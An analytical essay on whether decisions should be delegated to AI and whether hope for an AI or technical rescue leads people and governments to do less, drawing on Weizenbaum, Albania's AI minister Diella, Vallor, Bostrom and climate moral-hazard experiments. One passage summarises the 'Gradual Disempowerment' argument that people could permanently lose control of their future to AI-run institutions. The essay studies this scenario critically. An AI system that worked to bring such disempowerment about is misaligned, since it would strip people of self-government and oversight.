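Weizenbaum came to the question of delegation through his own invention. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. To his alarm, people confided in it, and some psychiatrists proposed to automate therapy. His colleague John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", asked what a judge knows that people could not tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question. He argued roughly as follows:

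1. Some choices, such as how to punish an offender or comfort a patient, call for judgement and not just calculation.
2. People acquire this judgement by living as human beings among others, with bodies, families and the knowledge that they will die.
3. However intelligent a computer becomes, it will not have lived such a life.
4. Therefore people ought not to give it these choices, even if it can produce answers.

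Today's systems have learned from an enormous record of human life, so they may predict what a wise judge would say far better than Weizenbaum expected. This weakens the argument that a machine lacks judgement because it has not lived a human life. His conclusion can still be defended on the ground that a convicted person is entitled to have someone take responsibility for the sentence.

In paragraphs 102 to 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo addresses judgements for which nobody answers. His argument is roughly that a judgement that changes someone's life needs a person who can explain it and accept the blame if it is wrong, which a machine cannot do. If the official blames the software, the supplier blames the data, and nobody has the job of checking either, then nobody is responsible for the judgement. Institutions should therefore not let machines make such judgements unless a person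 answers for them.

Leo also worries about alignment, because at present a few companies choose the values that AI systems will follow. If a system will affect everyone, a few people are settling a question that belongs to everyone. This applies even to a superintelligence that works perfectly, because its makers would have delegated decisions to it on everyone else's behalf, mostly without asking them.

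### Albania's minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed as a minister Diella, an AI system that appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress. Rama said it would take over decisions on public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. Albania's state information agency had first built Diella as a chatbot for public services, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

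Using software to award contracts is attractive because software cannot take bribes, but someone who wants to rig a contract can still bribe the people who write the conditions of the tender, choose the data and maintain the program. Delegating the decision to a machine therefore moves the opportunity for corruption to these people, who may be fewer and harder to watch.

The presidential decree that appointed the government made Rama formally responsible for creating and running Diella, so parliament could question him about it. The decree establishes whom to blame, but not who can explain a decision. If a company loses a tender because the software scored its bid at 71 and a rival's at 74, the company needs someone who can explain the difference and correct any mistake. A prime minister who knows nothing about the scoring can resign over it, but he cannot explain or correct it.

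In December 2025 a court placed the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged the agency's tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. The suspicions also include cooperation with a criminal group, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which reports on an inquiry by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The investigation was still open in September 2026, a year after Diella became a minister, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

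These are allegations against officials. Nobody has shown that Diella itself favoured any bidder, and it may not have had the chance to. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports that a human minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said the government aimed to bring AI into public procurement by the autumn of the following year. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj* gives the date only as the autumn. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that Diella has introduced a procurement reform in a video message.

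So Albania's experience is weak evidence of how well AI would judge tenders. It is more useful as evidence about the remedy for corruption, because prosecutors and journalists, not the virtual minister, exposed the suspected tender-rigging.

### Excuses

The charge that the hope excuses people who caused harm is only about blame. If AI made lung cancer easy to cure in 2040, the tobacco companies that hid evidence about smoking in the twentieth century would be no less guilty, because the people they misled would still have suffered and died. The cure would reduce the remaining harm, but it would not change what the companies knew or did.

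Harm is easier to excuse, at least in principle, when the person causing it expects it to be repaired. A builder who digs up a pavement after hiring someone to restore it is less reckless than one who has made no arrangements. But the strength of the excuse depends on how good the reasons are for expecting the repair. A company that pollutes today and counts on AI to clean up later needs better evidence than its own advertising.

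Blame can also disappear when people spread it over everybody. "We're not organized" describes humanity as a whole, although some governments have cut emissions steeply and some companies have lobbied against such cuts. Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher who wrote about guilt in Germany after the Second World War, objected that where all are guilty, nobody is. Techno-salvationists invite this problem when they blame human nature for war or climate change, because courts and voters cannot hold human nature accountable.

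After Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about refunds, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay a few hundred dollars. The ruling shows that ordinary law can still hold an organisation responsible for its software, if someone brings a case and the court is willing to apply the law.

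### After a rescue that succeeds

A rescue could work and still leave people unable to govern themselves. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, is one of the main critics who fear this. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she compares AI systems to mirrors because they reflect patterns in what people have already said and done. Her argument has four steps:

1. AI systems learned from the record of the past and tend to reproduce its patterns.
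2. Problems such as climate change require people to break with some of those patterns.
3. People learn to make wise choices by making difficult ones together and living with the results.
4. Therefore, if they leave such choices to AI, they are likely to repeat old mistakes and lose the skill they would need to do better.

AI has recently proved theorems that no one had managed to prove, which is evidence against the first step, at least as a general rule. Vallor could reply that a proof has a fixed standard of success, whereas people have to work out what kind of society they want. The point about practice is stronger because it does not depend on any weakness in AI. Better AI makes it more pressing, since people have less reason to practise something a machine does well.

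Medicine provides some evidence that using AI can erode people's skills. A 2025 study of four Polish centres looked at colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in about 28 per cent of these examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in about 22 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign AI at random, so something else may explain part of the fall, and spotting growths is a very different skill from governing a country.

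In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what people would do in a "solved world", where technology can achieve nearly anything. He mostly sets aside how humanity would get there. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which no one needs people's paid work, from deep redundancy, in which no one needs their effort for any practical purpose. For example, a pill could replace exercise, and a robot might bring up a child better than its parents. Bostrom thinks life could still be very good, with pleasure, beauty, friendship and activities that people value for their own sake. Some purposes, such as keeping a promise to a friend, would also survive because only a particular person can fulfil them.

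Self-government might be one of these. An election counts as self-government only if the citizens vote. But if an AI could always identify the better policy for them, they could either follow its advice or choose something worse. Voting might then become largely ceremonial. People who value being well governed could accept this, but those who value governing themselves would have lost something even though nothing had gone wrong.

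*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a worse possibility. People might still know how to govern but lose the power to do so. The argument runs:

1. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI could do more and more of this work better or more cheaply.
3. As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to serve them.
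4. Wealth, political power and culture influence one another, so a loss in one makes it harder to resist losses in the others.
5. Therefore people could permanently lose control of their future, even if no AI ever rebels.

Oil states are a partial precedent, because a government that does not depend on its citizens' taxes can more easily ignore them. Norway has oil and remains a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which is a reason to strengthen institutions before any rescue by AI. Retired people are another counterexample, since they do little paid work and governments still pay them pensions. But they live among workers who love them and who expect to grow old themselves, and an economy run by machines would have no such workers.

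Losing the ability to govern is more serious than losing a skill such as navigating by the stars, which most people never need. Even if a machine governs, people need to understand government to judge whether it is still governing well, and they may need to take over. If a system had a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one failure in a century would be about 63 per cent. The longer the system had worked before failing, the fewer people would remember how to govern without it.

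### In defence of the rescuers

Advocates can reply that someone who builds a remedy is taking responsibility. The researchers who developed the measles vaccine did more for children than they could have by nursing them one at a time. Most people also meet some duties by paying others, as when they fund a fire brigade instead of fighting fires themselves. This is a good defense of people who work on useful AI. It is weaker for people who merely expect it to arrive, since a town that plans to have a fire brigade in ten years still has to fight fires in the meantime. Builders also have to find out whether the remedy works and prepare for the possibility that it does not.

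Refusing AI's help can also harm people. Suppose a country tries 10,000 innocent people, and human judges wrongly convict 5 per cent of them while an AI would convict 2 per cent. By keeping the human judges, the country would convict 300 more innocent people. Anyone who follows Weizenbaum has to be able to justify that choice to those 300 people. Jonas faces the same difficulty, because his rule protects humanity from ruin but gives no special weight to patients who die while a cautious society waits.

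People can often accept AI's help without giving up responsibility. A judge, for example, could read an AI's assessment and still write the reasons for the verdict and answer for them on appeal. This would fail if judges approved whatever the AI suggested, so a court would need to check how often they disagreed with it and whether they were right to.

Advocates also point out that people can do both. A government can fund AI research and insulate houses in the same year, and the two may help each other. Money and attention are limited, but total spending is not fixed, and AI may make some of the other work cheaper. Experiments on behaviour are needed to find out whether people who expect a rescue keep doing their part, because arguments about what they could do can't settle it.

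### Which charges survive

The charges are strongest against the sufficiency claim, that advanced AI will be enough by itself. If that were true, waiting would make some sense, and people would have little reason to learn to govern themselves. The contribution claim is only that AI will help greatly if people and institutions do their part, so much of the objection does not apply to it.

The contribution claim contradicts postponement, so anyone who uses it as a reason to wait has misunderstood it. Nor does it excuse inaction, because it implies that anyone who does not do their part is at fault. Speakers can still avoid this implication by leaving the human part vague. No particular person or institution is responsible for "good governance", but if a speaker says that the health ministry must deliver the vaccine by a given year, people know whom to blame if it does not.

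The objection to delegating decisions to AI still holds in part. Even an AI that contributes only modestly to solving humanity's problems can take over a decision about a prisoner or a patient, so the question of who is responsible for that decision arises with ordinary tools as much as with superintelligence. Governments can address it case by case by naming someone who understands the system well enough to explain its decisions and has the power to reverse them.

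Loss of capacity is the hardest charge to answer because it could hold even if no one were lazy or dishonest. People could do their part for decades and gain a great deal from AI while slowly losing the ability to contribute. The contribution claim would still be true, but it would no longer be reassuring because its condition would not be met. To prevent this, people would have to pay to maintain skills they seldom use. Airlines already make pilots practise emergencies in simulators. A health ministry that lets AI plan its vaccinations would similarly need staff who could plan them without it, and would have to defend the cost every year that nothing went wrong.

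## Does trust in a technical rescue make people do less?

The charge that hope for AI displaces human responsibility implies that people who expect a rescue will do less than they otherwise would. Psychologists and economists have tested this prediction mostly on climate change, where the hoped-for rescue is scientific progress in general or a particular technology for cooling the planet. Their results apply to AI only to the extent that people respond to hope for AI in similar ways.

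### Technosalvation

In *The Dragons of Inaction* (2011), the psychologist Robert Gifford listed 29 psychological barriers to explain why people who worry about climate change often do little about it. One is "technosalvation", the belief that technology alone, or nearly alone, can solve the problem. He placed it beside trust in "suprahuman powers", which he illustrated with two groups of Pacific Islanders threatened by the rising sea. One group was buying higher ground in Australia, while the other trusted God's promise to Noah never to flood the Earth again.

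Gifford did not object to the belief that technology can help cut emissions. His evidence that the stronger belief holds people back was modest, because it came from remarks by members of the public in earlier research. Similar remarks are easy to find. In *Understanding what Australians find fearful and hopeful about climate change*, published in January 2026, one participant hoped for solutions that would not require "people to change their habits".

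Other psychologists later turned Gifford's list into a questionnaire. Respondents choose something they think they should do for the environment but don't do enough, such as eating less meat, and then rate 22 possible reasons from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Only one of the reasons is technosalvation, the idea that there is "not much point" in changing because the respondent feels "confident that technological innovators will solve environmental problems".

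Vieira, Castro and Souza (2023), in *Psychological barriers moderate the attitude-behavior gap for climate change*, gave the questionnaire to 937 people in Portugal. Most rejected technosalvation, which had an average rating of 1.90. They agreed more that their habits were too hard to change (3.11), and much more with an added statement that regulating the change was the government's responsibility (4.76). But the researchers recruited participants through a university mailing list and social media, and nearly all the participants were already worried about the climate. Technosalvation may be more common among people who would not answer such a survey.

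Among people with strong environmental attitudes, those who reported more barriers were less likely to act on those attitudes by reusing things, changing their diet or saving water and energy. Barriers made no clear difference to driving or flying. Vieira and colleagues analysed the barriers together, so these results do not show the effect of technosalvation alone. The technosalvation statement also fitted poorly with the four statements in its group, most of which deny any need to act. The group was slightly more consistent without it, which suggests that trusting inventors is partly separate from denying the problem.

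*Attitudes towards technology and their relationship with pro-environmental behaviour* (2024) reports three surveys of about 550 people each, using a Swiss questionnaire that separates two kinds of trust in technology. People with "techno-fix" attitudes had weaker intentions to behave in environmentally friendly ways, while those with techno-optimistic attitudes had stronger ones, apparently because they were more concerned about climate change. The distinction between these attitudes resembles the one between the sufficiency claim and the contribution claim.

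None of these surveys can show that trust in technology causes inaction. Someone who does not want to give up driving may start trusting in technology as an excuse, in which case changing that belief would not affect how much they drive.

### Belief in progress and the sense of control

Compensatory control theory is one explanation of how trust in a technical rescue could cause inaction. According to the theory, people need to feel that the world is orderly. They can get this feeling from their own power over events or from something outside themselves, such as God or a government, and when one source weakens, they rely more on the other. Rutjens (2012), in *Start making sense*, adds scientific progress to the outside sources, citing experiments he and his colleagues published in 2010. On this account, feeling powerless should strengthen people's belief in progress, and confidence in progress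 should reduce their need to act themselves.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. In 2018, Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on belief in God with 829 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Making people feel less in control did not increase their belief in a controlling God. In 2016, Olga Stavrova and colleagues found that people who believed in scientific and technological progress tended to feel more in control of their lives. That result is only a correlation, but it does not fit well with the idea that belief in progress mainly consoles the powerless.

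Marijn Meijers and Bastiaan Rutjens tested the second half of the account, that belief in progress reduces effort, in four experiments. They published these in *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014), and Rutjens's thesis contains an earlier version with full results. In three of the experiments, Dutch participants, mostly students, read one of two invented news articles. One described science as quickly overcoming disease and climate change, with electric cars and floating cities, and the other described it as advancing, but often too slowly for urgent problems. In the other experiment, participants unscrambled sentences containing words about either order or disorder.

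| People | What the researchers measured | After reading about progress or order | After reading about doubt or disorder | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | Feeling that life is random (1 to 7) | 3.49 | 4.01 | 0.5 |
| 106 | Green attitudes and intentions (1 to 7) | 4.97 | 5.35 | 0.5 |
| 41 | Green attitudes and intentions (1 to 7) | 5.15 | 5.95 | 1.0 |
| 41 (same people) | Organic products chosen, out of six | 1.95 | 3.10 | 0.6 |
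| About half of 84 | Share of the time a factory runs its pollution filters | 70% | 83% | 0.8 |

In the factory task, participants imagined managing a plant that had promised to run its filters 60 per cent of the time. Each extra 10 per cent would cost an imaginary €200,000. Half of the 84 participants first recalled an event they had fully controlled. Among them, the two articles made no clear difference. They ran the filters 76 per cent of the time after reading about progress and 72 per cent after reading about doubt. This supports compensatory control, because people who already felt in control had less need to restore order by cleaning up the factory.

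These are large effects for a 420-word article, and the small samples are a reason to doubt their size. With about 20 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.9 standard deviations or more, so it is likely to exaggerate any effect it finds. The difference in organic shopping also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The experiments also don't show which article changed people's behaviour, because none included a group that read something neutral. Reading about progress may have made people do less, or reading about doubt may have made them do more. The factory results fit the second explanation better. Three of the four groups ran the filters between 70 and 76 per cent of the time, while people who read the doubtful article without first recalling an event they controlled ran them 83 per cent of the time. If so, the main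 danger is that hope removes a worry that would have made people work harder.

### Good news about the climate

Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested whether a different kind of optimism, based on news that growth in carbon emissions had just slowed, would encourage people. In the main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to help than those who read the pessimistic one. The researchers had also considered that good news might make people feel more able to make a difference, but it did not.

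This is evidence of complacency, but not of complacency about technology, because the good news was about emissions that people had already avoided. By contrast, *Optimistic Environmental Messaging Increases State Optimism and in vivo Pro-environmental Behavior* reports an experiment in which optimistic messages made people do more, measured by their actions rather than their stated intentions. Good news can give people a reason to stop if it suggests that the problem is nearly solved, or a reason to continue if it suggests that effort works.

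### Telling people about geoengineering

The largest body of experiments concerns geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate. One kind, solar geoengineering, would reflect some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Another, carbon removal, would take carbon dioxide out of the air. Critics fear that people who hear about either will lose interest in cutting emissions. They call this moral hazard, as when a homeowner buys fire insurance and then takes less care to prevent fires. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* calls the term a misnomer and prefers "crowding out", because the experiments test whether merely discussing one remedy weakens support for another.

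Some early experiments found that people supported emissions cuts less after learning about a possible technical fix. In 2017 Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues reported that learning about carbon removal could have this effect by making climate change seem less threatening. In 2019 Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues found the same effect among Americans who read a very optimistic description of solar geoengineering, which suggested that people would not have to do much more. A more moderate description in the same study did not reduce support.

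Other researchers found the reverse. Christine Merk and colleagues published an experiment in 2016 in which Germans who read about solar geoengineering were willing to pay more to offset carbon emissions. One explanation is that the information worked as a "clarion call", because readers concluded that the problem must be grave if scientists were seriously thinking of spraying acid into the sky.

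Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, thought differences in method might explain the conflicting findings. Participants who know a study is about climate change may behave differently, and any text about the climate may affect them, whether or not it mentions geoengineering. The researchers therefore recruited 2,500 Americans for a study of current topics, kept the 2,284 who passed attention and comprehension checks, and mixed the climate text with others on abortion and gene editing. One group read about solar geoengineering, another about ordinary ways of cutting emissions, and a third about racism instead of the climate. Participants earned a little money by answering questions correctly and could give it to climate charities. The researchers also recorded clicks on climate petitions and asked about support for a carbon tax.

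Reading about geoengineering had no detectable effect, and further tests indicated that any effect was too small to matter much. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also mention a 2022 study of carbon removal in which Campbell-Arvai's research group used a similar comparison text and no longer found moral hazard.

Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*. Each of 2,509 Americans read a balanced account of solar geoengineering, an account of cutting emissions, both, or neither. Support for eight policies to cut emissions barely changed. Even people who read both supported the policies only 0.05 standard deviations more than those who read neither, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

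But people who read the account of geoengineering became less confident, by 0.14 standard deviations, that technology could solve global warming without large cuts in emissions. They also worried more that the world would end up using unproven technologies with harmful consequences. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when people trust a technical rescue, because learning about this one reduced their trust.

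Meijers and Rutjens described science as a success, and Raimi's most optimistic text described geoengineering as nearly enough. Those descriptions reduced effort or support, at least compared with less hopeful ones. Balanced texts, which described risks and left people with work to do, generally did not. This suggests that people do less when told that a remedy will be enough, not merely when they learn that it exists. Most of the studies measured the effect of one short text within minutes, so they provide little evidence about the effect of hearing the same promise for ten years.

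The average may also hide differences between people. In an experiment with 610 people in Britain, reported in *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument*, climate change sceptics were more likely to say that geoengineering would weaken their own motivation to change. But Antoan and colleagues found that people with little concern about global warming supported emissions cuts slightly more after reading about geoengineering. People may be poor at predicting how they will react, or the sceptics may have had little motivation to lose.

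### Governments and firms

Even if no member of the public does less, a government or a company might, and large organisations control much more of the outcome. A large coal power station emits around 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Keeping one open for an extra year would cancel out the savings from ten million people each cutting their emissions by half a tonne.

*Is carbon removal delaying emission reductions?*, a 2023 review, finds that researchers disagree largely because they study different things. Those who study individuals tend to treat moral hazard only as a change in personal attitudes, and leave out the politics and economics of carbon removal. The review argues for studying how companies and governments delay emission reductions in practice. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* also warns that individual attitudes reveal little about how corporations, industry groups or governments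 would behave.

The review also finds that displacement is common in the models governments use to plan emissions cuts. This happens because the models discount future costs. Suppose it costs $150 to avoid emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide today, and people expect to be able to remove a tonne for $300 in 25 years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the later removal costs $300 ÷ 1.05²⁵, or about $89 in today's money. A model designed to find the cheapest plan will therefore produce one that emits now and removes later. But nobody can yet check how reliable removal will be, and if only half of what is promised works, the cost per tonne doubles to about $177, making it cheaper to cut emissions today.

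*The Geoengineering Put* (2026) applies the same reasoning to solar geoengineering in an economic model. If geoengineering is certain to continue once it starts, people expect lower temperatures, so the best carbon tax is lower. Emissions rise, fossil fuels become more valuable, and the move to clean energy slows. Research on carbon removal also falls. If geoengineering might suddenly stop and let the warming it had masked return, removal research recovers, because only removal can get rid of the accumulated carbon. But in the model's main case, this happens only once carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million, compared with roughly 430 today.

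In this model, governments do less because that is the best response to a remedy that is certain to work, not because they are lazy or deceived. Doing less becomes dangerous when the remedy is less certain than people assume. The model shows what governments would have reason to do, though real governments may do more or less.

Companies have a further motive, because a future remedy can help them argue against present limits. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* predicts that vested interests will "surely" use geoengineering this way. Carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide at power stations and factories, offers some precedent. In the early 2000s the American and Australian governments refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on emissions, and promoted carbon capture as part of a technological alternative. Capture projects of all kinds now trap about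 50 million tonnes a year, a little over a thousandth of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. But both countries had powerful coal industries, and their governments might have refused the treaty even without carbon capture.

Research on a remedy can also reduce false hopes. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, critics once feared that experiments with ocean iron fertilisation would create moral hazard. The idea was to feed plankton iron so that they would absorb carbon dioxide. More than a dozen experiments at sea cast doubt on how well the method worked and raised concerns about side effects, and governments and funders largely lost interest.

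Group experiments suggest how governments might react to one another. Cherry and colleagues had people play a game in which they could pay to prevent shared climate damage. When a player could also use a risky technology that would affect everyone, players on average paid more towards prevention, perhaps to make sure that nobody would use it. In another game, which Talbot Andrews and colleagues described in 2022, participants playing policymakers expected citizens to make less effort if geoengineering was available, but the citizens did not. A real government could make the same mistake and withhold a useful technology as a result.

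### From climate change to AI

Displacement could be more likely with AI than with geoengineering. Most people would welcome a cure for cancer, but few want reflective particles in the sky, so fear of the remedy, which may explain the "clarion call", would give people less reason to keep working. Believers also expect AI to solve many problems at once, so the same hope could weaken effort on all of them. On the other hand, AI could remove the cause of a disease, whereas solar geoengineering only offsets some of the warming, and doing less of something else may be sensible if a cure is coming.

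When effective HIV drugs arrived in 1996, doctors feared that people would stop taking precautions. Nicole Crepaz and colleagues combined the results of 25 studies in 2004 and found that patients who took the drugs were no more likely than other patients to have unprotected sex. But people who believed that the drugs prevented transmission, or who worried less about unsafe sex because the drugs existed, had about 1.8 times the odds of having unprotected sex. This matches the climate studies, in which belief in a sufficient remedy matters more than whether the remedy exists. However, the HIV finding is only a correlation, and those who believed that the drugs prevented transmission were partly right. Later research showed that patients do not pass on the virus sexually if the drugs keep it at undetectable levels.

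There is more direct evidence that people try less hard when AI is already helping them. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters recommendations from AI systems of differing quality. Those with the better system spent less time and effort on each application and judged candidates less accurately than those with the worse one. But relying on a tool they already have is different from putting off work because a better one may arrive in ten years.

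The hope may also be too rare among the public to change much. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56 per cent of AI experts. The public was more hopeful about medical care, where 44 per cent expected a positive effect. These figures may have changed, as AI has advanced a great deal since then. If the gap remains, displacement is more likely among people who build AI, invest in it or advise governments about it, such as Eric Schmidt, than among voters.

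A good experiment on AI would test different claims about it separately. Researchers could randomly assign people to read that AI will cure most diseases within ten years, that it could do so if governments and patients do their part, that it will probably not do so, or something unrelated. Comparing the other groups with those who read the unrelated text would show whether hope reduces effort or doubt increases it, which Meijers and Rutjens could not determine. Researchers would first check that the texts had changed what people expected. They could then record whether people gave their own money to a vaccination charity, booked a health check or wrote to a politician about hospital funding, and check again some months later. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations reliably, they would need about 1,570 people in each group, or nearly 6,300 in all.

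Such an experiment would still cover only individuals. To learn about governments, researchers could give the same texts to officials and ask them to divide a health budget between present services and AI research. They could also check real budgets to see whether health ministries that come to expect AI to transform medicine then cut vaccination or training more than similar ministries without that expectation. Such cuts would be much stronger evidence of displacement than any executive's remark.
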